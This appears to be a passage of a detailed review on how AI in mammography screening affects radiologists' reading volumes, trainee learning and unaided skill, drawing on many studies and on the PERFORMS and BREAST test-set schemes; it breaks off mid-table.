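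Records of real screening show a weaker link between reading volume and cancer detection. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers in England, who read 6.1 million women's mammograms in three years. In its statistical model, someone who reads 2,000 mammograms a year recalls 5.8% of women and finds 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women, while someone who reads 10,000 recalls 4.5% and finds 7.7 per 1,000. The researchers could not calculate sensitivity because they could not link interval cancers to individual readers.

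AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* describes a Norwegian study of 121 radiologists by Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues. Sensitivity was 87% at 100 readings a year, 89% at 4,000 and 90% at 10,000. The false-positive rate before the consensus meeting was 5.3%, 4.0% and 3.6% at the same volumes. These rates give d′ values of roughly 2.7, 3.0 and 3.1, so most of the gain came below 4,000 readings. At 18,000 readings, radiologists found fewer cancers (3.9 per 1,000 examinations, against 4.7 at 10,000), but few radiologists read that many.

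Diana Buist and colleagues studied 120 US radiologists who read about 784,000 screening mammograms between 2002 and 2006. Sensitivity averaged 85% and did not differ significantly with volume, but those with the lowest volumes had more false positives. Buist told Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2011) that the United States should require radiologists to read 1,000 or 1,500 screening mammograms a year and do some diagnostic work (reading images of women with symptoms or a suspicious screening result).

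Smaller studies have produced conflicting results. Of two British studies with 37 readers each, one found that high-volume readers in the East Midlands recalled fewer women, while the other found that volume made no difference in Scotland. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity and five that found a positive one. For specificity, five studies found no significant link, five found a positive link, and one found a negative link.

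The scarcity of cancers may explain some of this disagreement. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, note that screening finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 examinations, too few for most studies to measure sensitivity well. A radiologist who reads 480 mammograms a year would see about two cancers. False positives are far more common, so a link between reading volume and the false-positive rate is easier to detect.

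### Why busy readers may be better for other reasons

These studies compared people with different reading volumes rather than changing anyone's volume, so the busiest may have been better readers to begin with. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* raises the possibility that services encourage their most accurate readers to take on more work. Breast specialists may also read more than general radiologists, and the researchers had no data on how long each person had been reading. Buist's team compared each year's volume with the next year's performance, but that does not solve the problem, because a good reader with a high volume one year will probably still be good the next.

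Session length could also explain part of the link between volume and skill. High-volume readers tend to read for longer at a time, and there is some evidence that specificity improves during a session. If so, a reader with fewer cases could keep this benefit by reading them in fewer, longer sessions.

Career experience also seems to matter. In Norway, the false-positive rate before consensus was 6.7% for radiologists who had read 500 screening mammograms in total, 3.6% at 20,000 and 3.2% at 100,000. Someone who reads 8,000 a year reaches 20,000 in two and a half years, so most established readers would already have read that many when AI arrived. A new reader who reads 4,480 a year would need about four and a half years. But past experience may not be enough if volume falls very low. In one test-set study, years of experience did not make up for reading fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year.

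Volume studies are indirect evidence about how AI affects reading skill. Many low-volume readers in these studies may never have read much, while a radiologist who loses work to AI may have read tens of thousands of mammograms. That radiologist would also see a different mix of images, often with the software's output on the screen.

### The official minimums and one reader's 8,000 mammograms

Readers in the English programme must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, according to *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* (updated August 2025). That number came from expert opinion. When the English researchers did their study, up to 1,000 of the 5,000 could be mammograms of women with symptoms. Under Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), arbitrators should read at least 4,000 screening mammograms and be the first reader for 1,500 cases.

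The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest reading between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. They rate the evidence for this range as "very low certainty".

The American rule is much less demanding. Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, the federal regulations in force in July 2026, a physician must have read 960 mammograms in the previous 24 months, an average of 480 a year. A physician who falls short must read up to 240 under supervision before working independently again. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm wrote that decades of research had not settled the effect of annual volume on screening quality.

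Suppose that a reader's 8,000 readings a year fall by 44%:

8,000 × (1 − 0.44) = 4,480

| Minimum | Readings a year | Reader with 4,480 | Starting volume needed to stay above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 5,000 | 520 too few | About 8,930 |
| European Commission | 3,500 | 980 to spare | 6,250 |
| United States | 480 on average | 4,000 to spare | About 860 |

The reader could easily make up the shortfall in England by also reading 520 mammograms of women with symptoms, if these still counted. But 8,000 is a high starting point, since the typical consultant radiologist in the English study read about 5,500 screening mammograms a year. A 44% cut would leave about 3,100, which is below both the English and European minimums.

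If the link between reading volume and recall in England were entirely causal, a reader who went from 8,000 to 4,480 mammograms a year would recall about 5.4% of women instead of 4.8%, and would find the same share of cancers. That is about 25 extra recalls a year, some of which arbitration would overturn. The true effect is probably smaller, because readers who are already better may read more.

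### Fewer readings each, or fewer readers

How much each person's volume falls also depends on staffing. Suppose ten people share 80,000 readings, enough to double-read 40,000 women's mammograms. Triage like MASAI's would leave 44,800 readings. The service could keep all ten people at 4,480 readings each, or keep eight at 5,600 each, which meets the English minimum. Five or six people could do all the work at about their old volume of 8,000 each.

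If AI replaced one of the two human readers, 40,000 readings would remain, or 4,000 for each of the ten readers. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a Danish simulation on more than 249,000 mammograms in which replacing the second reader with AI reduced the number of readings by 48.7%.

Arbitration can make the reduction in readings smaller. *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports on the British study of 115,973 old mammograms, in which readings fell 32%, from 288,616 to 195,983. If every mammogram had two ordinary readings before the change and one after, the remaining readings, presumably arbitration, rose from about 57,000 to about 80,000. At that rate, a reader with 8,000 readings would keep about 5,400, but more of them would be disputed cases. Senior staff might do most of those, since Public Health England wants arbitrators to have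 at least two years' experience.

Reading volume falls most if nobody reads the mammograms that the software scores as low-risk. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software in PRAIM had cleared the 56.7% of mammograms it tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. A reader with 8,000 mammograms would then have only about 3,460 left to read. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, the software cleared two-thirds of the examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. At that rate, the same reader would have about 2,700 left.

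A programme that followed the European Commission's guidelines on AI would avoid most of this. The guidelines suggest that two people, supported by AI, should still read each mammogram, and advise against a single reader with AI. They rate the evidence for both as very low certainty.

The English programme already protects reading volumes when work moves between hospitals. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* allows a service to read images for another only if its own readers still meet the minimum, and requires both services to make sure that their readers read enough images. A similar rule could apply when software takes over some of the reading.

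### Normal images and cancers

Triage mostly removes normal images, while replacing a reader removes a share of all images, including those with cancer. The next table shows the difference for a reader who starts with 8,000 readings, using the earlier example of 700 cancers among 100,000 women. It assumes the service keeps all its readers, and it leaves out arbitration. The last row uses the Norwegian shares from the same example, in which software clears the lowest-scored 70% of mammograms.

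| Arrangement | Readings a year | Readings with cancer | Readings without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything | 8,000 | 56 | 7,944 |
| Two people read the top tenth, one reads the rest | 4,400 | 52 | 4,348 |
| AI replaces one reader | 4,000 | 28 | 3,972 |
| AI clears the lowest 70%, two people read the rest | 2,400 | About 54 | About 2,346 |

Triage hardly changes how many cancers the reader sees, while replacement halves the number. If the service employed fewer readers under triage to keep each at 8,000 readings, each would see about 95 cancers a year. But most of those cancers would have a high AI score, giving the reader less practice at finding cancer without help.

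Normal images probably teach readers which odd-looking tissue they can ignore. That would explain why higher reading volume is linked to fewer false recalls more often than to more cancers found. Hovda, Sagstad and colleagues (2024), in *Initial interpretation scores of screening mammograms and cancer detection in BreastScreen Norway*, found that radiologists with more career readings gave a larger share of examinations the lowest suspicion score. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms and seven who did not had almost the same sensitivity on 200 cases (85% and 84%), but specificity was 66% for the routine readers and 56% for the others.

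The normal images that triage removes may be the least useful for maintaining reading skill. Many are so clearly normal that a reader clears them in seconds, while ambiguous ones are more likely to get a high AI score and stay with two readers. But a reader who sees fewer normal images may lose some sense of how much healthy tissue varies. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

Replacement makes it harder to notice that a reader is getting worse. For a reader whose exams include 28 cancers a year, a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% would mean only about three more misses a year, which could easily be chance. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm propose that volume rules also require a minimum number of detected cancers, which could include known cancers in practice sets. Under such a rule, replacement would cause more concern than triage, even though both leave a similar number of readings.

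### What readers learn from each other

When only one of a mammogram's two readers flags a cancer, the other can learn about the miss soon afterwards. In the English study's model, these "discrepant cancers" occur at a rate of 0.97 per 1,000 readings for someone who reads 2,000 mammograms a year and 0.46 for someone who reads 15,000. Someone who reads 8,000 would have about 0.7 per 1,000, or five or six a year if the rate is the same for first and second readings. The researchers warn that these rates depend partly on who reads with whom and on how the centre settles disagreements.

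A person who reads alone and clears a cancer does not find out until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, which in England is three years later. A second reader might point out the mistake sooner. Under triage, two people would still read 600 of the 700 cancers in the example, so most of this feedback would continue. One person would read the other 100, which the software scored low, without a second reader.

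If AI replaces the second reader, its reading can still differ from the human reader's, and the arbitrator's decision then provides feedback. Judging by the British figures, such disagreements might even become more common. But the software may give only a mark and a score, whereas a colleague can explain what looked suspicious and talk through a borderline case.

Readers also learn from discussing and reviewing cases. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, which applies in England, they should attend team meetings and review interval cancers where this is part of their role. Their annual appraisal covers their recall rate, detection rate and discrepant cancers. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm think that consensus meetings and follow-up tests mainly teach readers about false positives, because most recalled women turn out to be healthy. Readers who see what happens to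 the women they recall may therefore be able to maintain their specificity while reading fewer mammograms.

### Using the time that AI frees

Reading less could improve a radiologist's skill if the time saved goes to work that teaches more. EEPRU's *Theme 4*, a research plan from a British health economics unit, lists assessment clinics, team meetings and imaging for women with symptoms among the possible uses of radiologists' time. Public Health England states that the skill to arbitrate comes partly from making decisions in assessment clinics and reviewing cases. A radiologist could also spend the time teaching or reading practice cases without AI.

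Buist's results provide some support, since radiologists who did more diagnostic work alongside screening found more cancers. But they also had more false positives, so they may simply have been more willing to recall women.

At 30 to 60 seconds per reading, dropping 3,520 readings frees a modest 29 to 59 hours a year, enough for perhaps 7 to 15 half-day clinics. The benefit also depends on the service not filling those hours with unrelated work.

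Less reading could also reduce fatigue. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* suggests that tiredness and time pressure may explain why Norwegian radiologists did worse above 10,000 readings a year. A 44% cut would take a radiologist from 18,000 readings a year to about 10,080, just above the 4,000 to 10,000 that Hoff's team considers best. A radiologist at 8,000 is already in that range and has less to gain.

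Staff shortages may keep volumes up in any case. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports that Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs and may have 40% fewer by 2028. If seven readers had to do the work of ten in the earlier example, each would read about 11,400 mammograms a year. After a 44% cut, each would still read 6,400, well above the English minimum. In practice, an understaffed service may have a backlog instead of such busy readers, but they would then use part of the time saved to clear it.

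No professional body appears to have said what minimum reading volume should apply once AI has reduced how much people read. Recent simulations don't show what it should be, because they reuse decisions that readers made at their old volumes. EEPRU plans to model how three ways of introducing AI would affect workforce capacity and cost. EDITH's outcomes, as listed on ISRCTN, include workload. But to find out whether lower volume makes people worse at reading, the researchers would need to compare each reader's unaided results before and after that reader's volume changed.

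## Studies of trainees who learn with AI readings on the screen

Most of the evidence on reading volume comes from people who can already read mammograms or ECGs, but many trainees will now learn to read them with an AI's reading on the screen.

### The first reading and its correction

Radiology residents (trainee radiologists) learn largely by apprenticeship. Under the University of Toledo's rules, residents review images with an attending (a fully qualified radiologist) during normal working hours. On call, they often must give a preliminary reading alone, which an attending reviews the next day. Residents therefore spend several years committing to answers and then finding out where they were wrong. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture* that time to review preliminary reports with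 a senior is limited, so some trainees learn more than others.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several skills that trainees practise on each case: searching the image, recognising relevant features, ignoring irrelevant ones, combining the relevant features into a diagnosis and judging how confident to be. An AI reading already on the screen changes the search most, because the resident can start from the marked spot and may look less carefully elsewhere.

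An AI reading on the screen makes the attending's correction less informative. If the AI marks a cancer and the resident reports it, neither the resident nor the attending learns whether the resident would have found it alone. The resident may read as many cases as before but get less search practice from each.

### Gains while the AI is on

Many studies of trainees and AI measure only how well the trainees read with AI's help. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read all 500 without AI and then, after a month's break, with it.

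| Readers | Sensitivity without / with AI | Specificity without / with AI | Seconds per case without / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% / 61.6% | 94.6% / 96.3% | 70 / 50 |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% / 64.1% | 96.7% / 96.7% | 58 / 50 |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% / 70.5% | 96.0% / 97.0% | 81 / 70 |

Sensitivity rose significantly in both groups of residents but not among the consultants. The residents' specificity did not fall, so they were not just calling more images suspicious. However, their AUC rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, which chance could explain. Everyone read without AI first, so familiarity with the task could account for some of the improvement, particularly in speed.

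Even a perfectly measured gain of this kind would not measure learning. Suppose a resident finds 57 of 100 cancers alone and 62 with AI. After a year of reading with AI, the same resident might find 50, 57 or 70 alone, and the original gain of five is consistent with all three. In the Singapore study, the AI by itself had an AUC of 0.93, higher than either group of residents achieved with its help, so the residents could have scored better by copying it, without learning anything about mammograms.

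A smaller study shows how much individuals can differ. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues, 2025), two trainees and two general radiologists in Malaysia read 434 mammograms without and then with AI. With AI, one trainee's sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 84.0%, while specificity rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 both times, so this trainee became more cautious about calling images suspicious but no better at telling cancer from normal. The other trainee's d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.6. The abstract reports significant improvement in every group of readers, but the pooled differences in the paper's results are not significant.

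Experienced readers sometimes gain at least as much from an aid as beginners do. In *Accuracy and Interpretation Time of Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Blume and colleagues (2013) tested CAD on breast MRI scans. Sensitivity rose from 77% to 83% among novices and from 84% to 91% among experienced readers. Residents gained more in *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, where their sensitivity for broken bones was 58% alone and 77% with AI.

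*Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* measures the effects of learning and assistance separately. Its 26 readers judged 68.0% of nodules correctly at the start, 71.2% after studying 3,000 cases, and 75.8% when they also had AI assistance. Only the first rise, of about three percentage points, shows learning. Comparing only the first and last scores would have made the learning effect look more than twice as large.

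### Eight residents in Brescia

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight radiology residents at a large hospital in Brescia, Italy. The residents scored lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, giving each of six lung regions 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 18. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available on a click, and 50 with those scores always visible. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's scores in 70% of cases.

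The eight residents made significantly smaller errors with either form of AI. Easier images don't explain this, since five experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets used with AI. The residents' agreement with each other also rose, from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with AI on request and 0.81 with AI always visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because agreement would also rise if all eight moved towards the same AI scores.

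The researchers describe the residents as resilient to deskilling because they did not follow the AI's worst mistakes. When the AI was wrong by two to three points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. Beyond three points, their errors levelled off at an average of just under three. This suggests they noticed gross mistakes but often accepted moderate ones. The comparison measures automation bias rather than deskilling, and does so incompletely because the residents never scored those X-rays without AI.

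The experiment cannot show whether using AI made the residents more or less skilled, because each set was different and the residents took no unaided test after using the AI.

### Tests with the AI switched off

A few randomised studies have trained learners with AI and then tested them without it. Cheng and colleagues taught Taiwanese medical students to find hip fractures on X-rays. He and colleagues ran two experiments in which Chinese medical trainees judged whether lung nodules on CT scans were cancerous. Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource*, taught ultrasound residents to sort thyroid nodules into standard risk categories. Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, taught students to grade the depth of tooth decay.

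| Study | Learners compared | Training with AI | Delay before unaided test | Correct after training with / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 30 medical students | 100 X-rays with heatmaps | 1 week | 84.9% / 78.7% |
| He and colleagues, first experiment | 168 novices | 10 teaching cases | None | 71.0% / 67.8% |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | 160 novices | 15 practice cases | None | 87.7% / 77.8% |
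| Fu and colleagues | 52 residents | 20 teaching cases | None | 71.0% / 62.5% |
| Fu and colleagues, repeat test | The same 52 | The same 20 cases | 4 weeks | 62.3% / 58.7% |
| Alkattan and colleagues | 79 dental students | 20 X-rays | 1 day | 46.2% / 45.6% |

None of these results suggests that a short period of training with AI harms unaided reading. The evidence that it helps is mixed.

In the hip study, the AI group received 100 more practice images than the other group, so the extra practice alone could explain why they improved more. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* contrasts this study with a trial by Dao and colleagues, in which AI made no significant difference to students' reading of chest X-rays. Those students practised on only 15 cases, and their software was less accurate because it had to look for several kinds of abnormality.

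The experiments by He are the largest and most informative. In the first, everyone attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. For half of the participants, the workshop also showed the AI's outline of each nodule, its estimated chance of cancer and seven measurements. When both groups then read 30 scans without AI, those who had seen the AI's output got about one more scan right. The control workshop covered the same cases without these annotations, so a teacher's own labels might have worked as well. A third group trained without AI but used it during the test, and scored 75.5%. Using AI during the test therefore improved scores more than twice as much as training with it did.

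In the second experiment, participants read the first 15 scans with AI and the next 15 without it. On the second set, they got one or two more right than people who had worked alone throughout. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that seeing an AI answer on the screen prevents learning. Participants disagreed with the AI on 76% of the scans it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right, so they were not simply copying it. The top 3% won a cash prize, which also gave participants a reason to concentrate.

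He's team also examined whether learners came to make the same mistakes as one another, which would make double reading less useful. They simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. Committees trained in the AI workshop scored 73.3%, which was 6.4 percentage points below the 79.7% expected if members' errors had been independent. The shortfall for committees trained without AI was 5.1 points. In the second experiment, however, practising with AI halved the shortfall from 5.2 points to 2.6. An AI-based lesson may teach learners to make the same mistakes, while working through cases with AI seems to leave their errors more varied.

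Fu's residents examined inconsistencies in the AI's output rather than taking it as the answer. The software often rated two views of the same nodule differently, and a teacher asked the residents to explain why and decide which view to trust. Immediately afterwards, they answered 1.7 more questions out of 20 correctly than conventionally taught residents. Four weeks later the difference was 0.7, which could be due to chance. The control group was not prompted to compare views, so the benefit may have come from the prompts rather than the AI. The same teacher taught both groups, starting with the control group, and may have improved with practice.

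The dental students' scores hardly differed between the groups, and neither group scored better after the hour of training than before, so the trial had little chance of showing whether AI helps or hinders learning. The researchers credit AI training with making students faster, but the AI group was already faster before training, and both groups finished about four minutes sooner afterward.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month trial in several hospitals, in which residents with AI-assisted training diagnosed thyroid nodules more accurately than those with conventional training. It also describes a breast ultrasound trial in which 12 residents learned by themselves, with CAD or from an expert, with average scores of 38, 52 and 54 out of 100, respectively. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and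 Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists went through four rounds of training and examination, and those who trained with AI scored 97.1%, compared with 95.8% for the others. These results are evidence of independent skill only if the trainees took the tests without the software.

The short unaided tests also leave out much of what makes screening difficult. Every CT scan in He's experiments contained a nodule, Fu's residents classified nodules already found for them, and the dental students graded tooth surfaces chosen for them. A radiologist reading screening mammograms has to search through hundreds of normal images to find each cancer. AI might help trainees learn what cancer looks like while giving them too little practice at finding it, and these experiments would mostly miss that lack of practice.

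### Tutor or answer key

Supporters see AI as a tutor that is always available. *Revolutionizing radiology education* describes platforms that give each learner immediate feedback without a teacher present. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* suggests that software could choose cases to fill gaps in a trainee's experience, generate images of rare diseases and show teachers where a trainee is weak. This could help most where senior staff have little time to teach. Savardi's team propose that AI supplement discussions with colleagues, not replace them.

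Much of this can be done without showing trainees the AI's reading of a new case. Software could select old mammograms with known outcomes, let the trainee answer, and then reveal the biopsy result, so that the trainee learns from the true diagnosis instead of the AI's reading. In He's experiments, the AI misclassified 5 of the 30 test scans, and a trainee who treated its output as the truth would have learned those mistakes.

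The opposing worry is that trainees stop making the effort that builds skill. In interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, radiologists feared that residents who always had AI support might never develop diagnostic intuition, though they mostly described this as a future risk. He and colleagues cite a study by Bastani et al. in which school students practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave complete solutions, and did worse once they lost access to it. The effect was smaller for students who received hints. Professional Go players, however, made better decisions in tournaments after studying the moves of an AI stronger than any human.

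*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* acknowledges that fracture software might reduce trainees' direct experience, but compares it to the calculator, which it argues ultimately improved students' mathematics. The comparison is only partly convincing, because hospitals expect radiologists to notice when the AI has missed a cancer, while people rarely need to catch a calculator's mistakes.

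Both positions may be right, but about different ways of using the software. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that passively accepting AI output encourages overreliance, while comparing it with one's own reasoning may support learning. He's second experiment partly supports this, because its participants evidently questioned the AI. But they worked through only 15 cases with it, for a prize, and a tired resident with a long list of cases has more reason to accept the AI's answer and move on.

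### Rules for training with AI

The most specific proposal comes from a 2026 article by Wu, Gaube, Colak and Patlas in the *Canadian Association of Radiologists Journal*. *Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift*, a summary of the article, reports that they want junior trainees to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, where feasible. They would also keep some reading free of AI and, where appropriate, test trainees both with and without it. Sánchez similarly recommends forming a hypothesis before consulting the software, but presents this as an untested idea.

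Reading a case before seeing the AI's output makes sense because it restores the attempt and correction that apprenticeship depends on, and it records what the trainee would have missed. However, none of the studies with unaided tests compared trainees who saw the AI's output before answering with trainees who saw it afterwards. Participants in He's second experiment could see the output throughout their practice cases and still learned. A trainee who answers first might also ignore a useful correction, as readers in the Siena ECG experiment often did, unless a teacher follows it up.

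Residents may accept such a rule fairly readily. Savardi's residents preferred to see the AI's scores after forming their own view, and none wanted to work without AI. The added time is also modest. The junior residents in Singapore took about 20 seconds longer per mammogram without AI, or between five and six hours over 1,000 mammograms.

The evidence for AI-free sessions is also mostly indirect. These sessions guarantee some practice at searching, but no trial has shown how many sessions a trainee needs. Participants in He's experiment read well once they no longer had the AI, but the experiment did not include people who had used it for months.

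Some institutions have broader rules. Under *Residents and Fellows*, a policy of the Michigan medical school WMed, trainees should use AI under faculty supervision when it contributes to clinical decisions. Programmes may also require them to show competence before using certain tools independently. This check could protect unaided skill if it included reading without the tool, but not if it tested only whether trainees could operate the software.

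Other proposals focus on teaching trainees to recognise the AI's failures. In a 2018 commentary reported by Radiology Business, Tajmir and Alkasab suggested standard teaching cases on which the software does well or badly. The American College of Radiology's *AI Powered Learning for Smarter Radiology Education* also recommends using AI errors as teaching material. Fu's trial offers some support, since discussing the software's inconsistent output at least did not hold residents back. But trainees must be able to read the image to see that the software is wrong.

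Tajmir and Alkasab also asked whether first-year residents should have AI at all. Seven years later, *Radiology AI training and assessment* still lists this as an open question, along with whether professional examinations should change now that AI is part of routine work. An examination that allowed AI throughout would resemble the job more closely, but a trainee who cannot read images without AI could pass it.

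## Test sets as a check on how readers perform without AI

Britain and Australia test qualified breast screening readers on fixed collections of mammograms with known outcomes. If readers keep taking these tests without AI after they start using it at work, their scores could show whether their unaided skill changes.

### PERFORMS and BREAST

The British scheme is Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening (PERFORMS). Every UK screening reader must take part (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*), and there are two sets of 60 cases a year. According to PERFORMS, screening centres send in difficult cases without the women's names, and expert radiologists judge how hard each one is and whether it suits the scheme. A biopsy confirms each cancer, and a case counts as healthy only if the woman's mammogram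 three years later is also normal.

Readers work at their usual screens, mark anything suspicious and rate it from normal to malignant. They immediately see how their answers compare with the experts' opinions. Once everyone has finished, they also see how their results compare with anonymized results from the rest of the country.

The scheme flags a reader as an outlier if their cancer detection or AUC is far below their colleagues'. The cut-off is one and a half times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile. For example, if the middle half of readers found between 80% and 90% of the cancers, the cut-off would be 65%. The organisers notify the reader and the regional quality assurance office, which may lead to advice, further training or a review of the reader's work.

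This rule is good at finding readers who have fallen well behind, but it would miss one who slipped from 88% to 80%. It would also miss a decline that affected everybody, because the cut-off would fall with the scores, so a gradual national loss of skill through AI would probably produce no extra outliers.

Australia's scheme, the BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy (BREAST), started in 2011. A typical set has 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer, according to Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*. The images come from screening libraries in Australia and New Zealand. BREAST's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises readers to allow two hours for a set. After finishing it, they can see the answer to every case. They may repeat a set, but only the first attempt counts in BREAST's reports.

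Readers earn professional development points through BREAST, whose main stated role is self-assessment. It has no national cut-off like the British one, but according to BREAST, a reader's service leaders can ask for the results. A lead radiologist can also refer a reader to take a set. Of 135 readers with screening records in New South Wales, 66 had completed at least one set by the end of 2018. BREAST is therefore less useful for tracking a whole workforce, since readers who doubt their skill may not take part.

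Researchers have also used PERFORMS to compare AI with people. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* describes a 2023 study in which Yan Chen and colleagues gave an AI program two of its test sets that 552 readers had already taken. At the program's usual threshold, its sensitivity was 84% and the readers' was 90%, a difference that chance could explain. The program's specificity was higher, at 89% compared with 76% for the readers.

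*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that covers ten test sets from 2012 to 2023. In all, 1,258 people completed 7,015 readings, with an average sensitivity of 87.5% and specificity of 79.2%. For studying deskilling, these human scores are more valuable than the AI's because they provide an average of five or six unaided measurements per reader from before AI was in routine use in British screening.

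### How well test scores match practice

Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared US radiologists' test scores with their screening records. They randomly assigned each of 83 radiologists to one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set two years later. The team calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if radiologists rank in the same order on the test and in the clinic, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

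Across all the sets, the correlations were 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and chance could explain both. The choice of cases seemed to matter a good deal. On two sets with 15 cancers each, a third of them subtle, the correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) and 0.24 for specificity. On the sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

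In the figure of 0.46, radiologists got credit for recalling the correct woman even if they suspected the wrong breast. When they had to pick the correct breast, the figure fell to 0.35. Both figures are also based on comparing the radiologists' decisions with an expert panel's view of who needed recalling, so they measure agreement with experts as well as cancer detection.

Subtle cancers should make a better test, because a cancer that everyone finds does not help distinguish good readers from poor ones. The reason fewer cancers should help is less clear, although having fewer does bring the test closer to ordinary work. The contrast may also be partly chance, since it rests on 36 sensitivity results from the harder sets with 15 cancers and 26 from the sets with 30.

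Correlations can be low even if the tests measure the right skill, because the clinical records are noisy too. In the comparison with the first four sets, the average radiologist had read only 26 mammograms with cancer over three years. Suppose that radiologists' true sensitivities average 85%, with a standard deviation of about five points, and that the test measures exactly the skill they use at work. With 35 cancers in the test and 26 in the clinic, chance alone would reduce the expected correlation from 1 to about 0.37.

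British studies have also found a real but weak relationship between test scores and performance at work. Miglioretti and colleagues cite correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 from a study of 39 UK readers. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) matched the scores of 447 readers to three years of screening. Readers who found many cancers at work had higher test AUCs than those who found few and recalled many women. In the fuller analysis of 452 readers, the correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for recall. Readers who had been outliers on the test at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women at work, compared with 7.9 for other readers.

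In an Australian study, *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) tested whether readers make the same decisions in a test as they do at work. They gave ten experienced readers 200 mammograms that each had read in the clinic up to five years earlier. Agreement between the old and new decisions, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.72 when readers repeated the work in their own clinic, 0.73 in a laboratory, and 0.69 in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions scored 0.77, so the tests came fairly close to the best agreement to be expected.

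The agreement is weaker than these values suggest. With only two readings, a W of 0.5 means no relationship, and 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.44. Even the readers who repeated the same test reached only 0.54. Readers evidently change their minds about difficult mammograms, whether or not they are being tested.

Soh and colleagues also warn that tests may inflate sensitivity, which tended to be higher on the test than in the clinic. Their choice of cases probably explains some of the difference. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity on these cases was about 50% by design. Some of the misses were presumably bad luck, and a second reading would correct those even if the reader tried no harder.

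### What one sitting can show

Suppose that a reader's true sensitivity is 85% and that a set contains 35 cancers, as the two sets in the 2023 AI comparison did on average. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 35) = 0.118

or about 12 percentage points either way. A reader with exactly the same skill could score 74% in one sitting and 94% in the next. A five-point fall in sensitivity means missing fewer than two extra cancers, so a single sitting cannot show it.

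The margin is slightly smaller for an estimate of how the reader would do on those particular cases alone. If the reader would always find 20 of the cancers and had a 65% chance of finding each of the other 15, the margin would be about 10 points, which is still far too wide.

The margin of error is wider when comparing two sittings, about 17 points, because chance affects both scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in one reader, a study would need about 900 cancers before the change and 900 after it. That would take 26 PERFORMS sittings, or 13 years, on each side of the change, and the reader may retire before the study ends.

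Even so, a test is much quicker than waiting for results from the clinic. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would need 5,000 ordinary readings, the English minimum for a year, to see 35 cancers.

Adding sittings or readers narrows the margin, as the table shows for the same sensitivity of 85%.

| Who takes the test | Readings of cancers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, one set | 35 | ±12 points |
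| One reader, four sets over two years | 140 | ±6 points |
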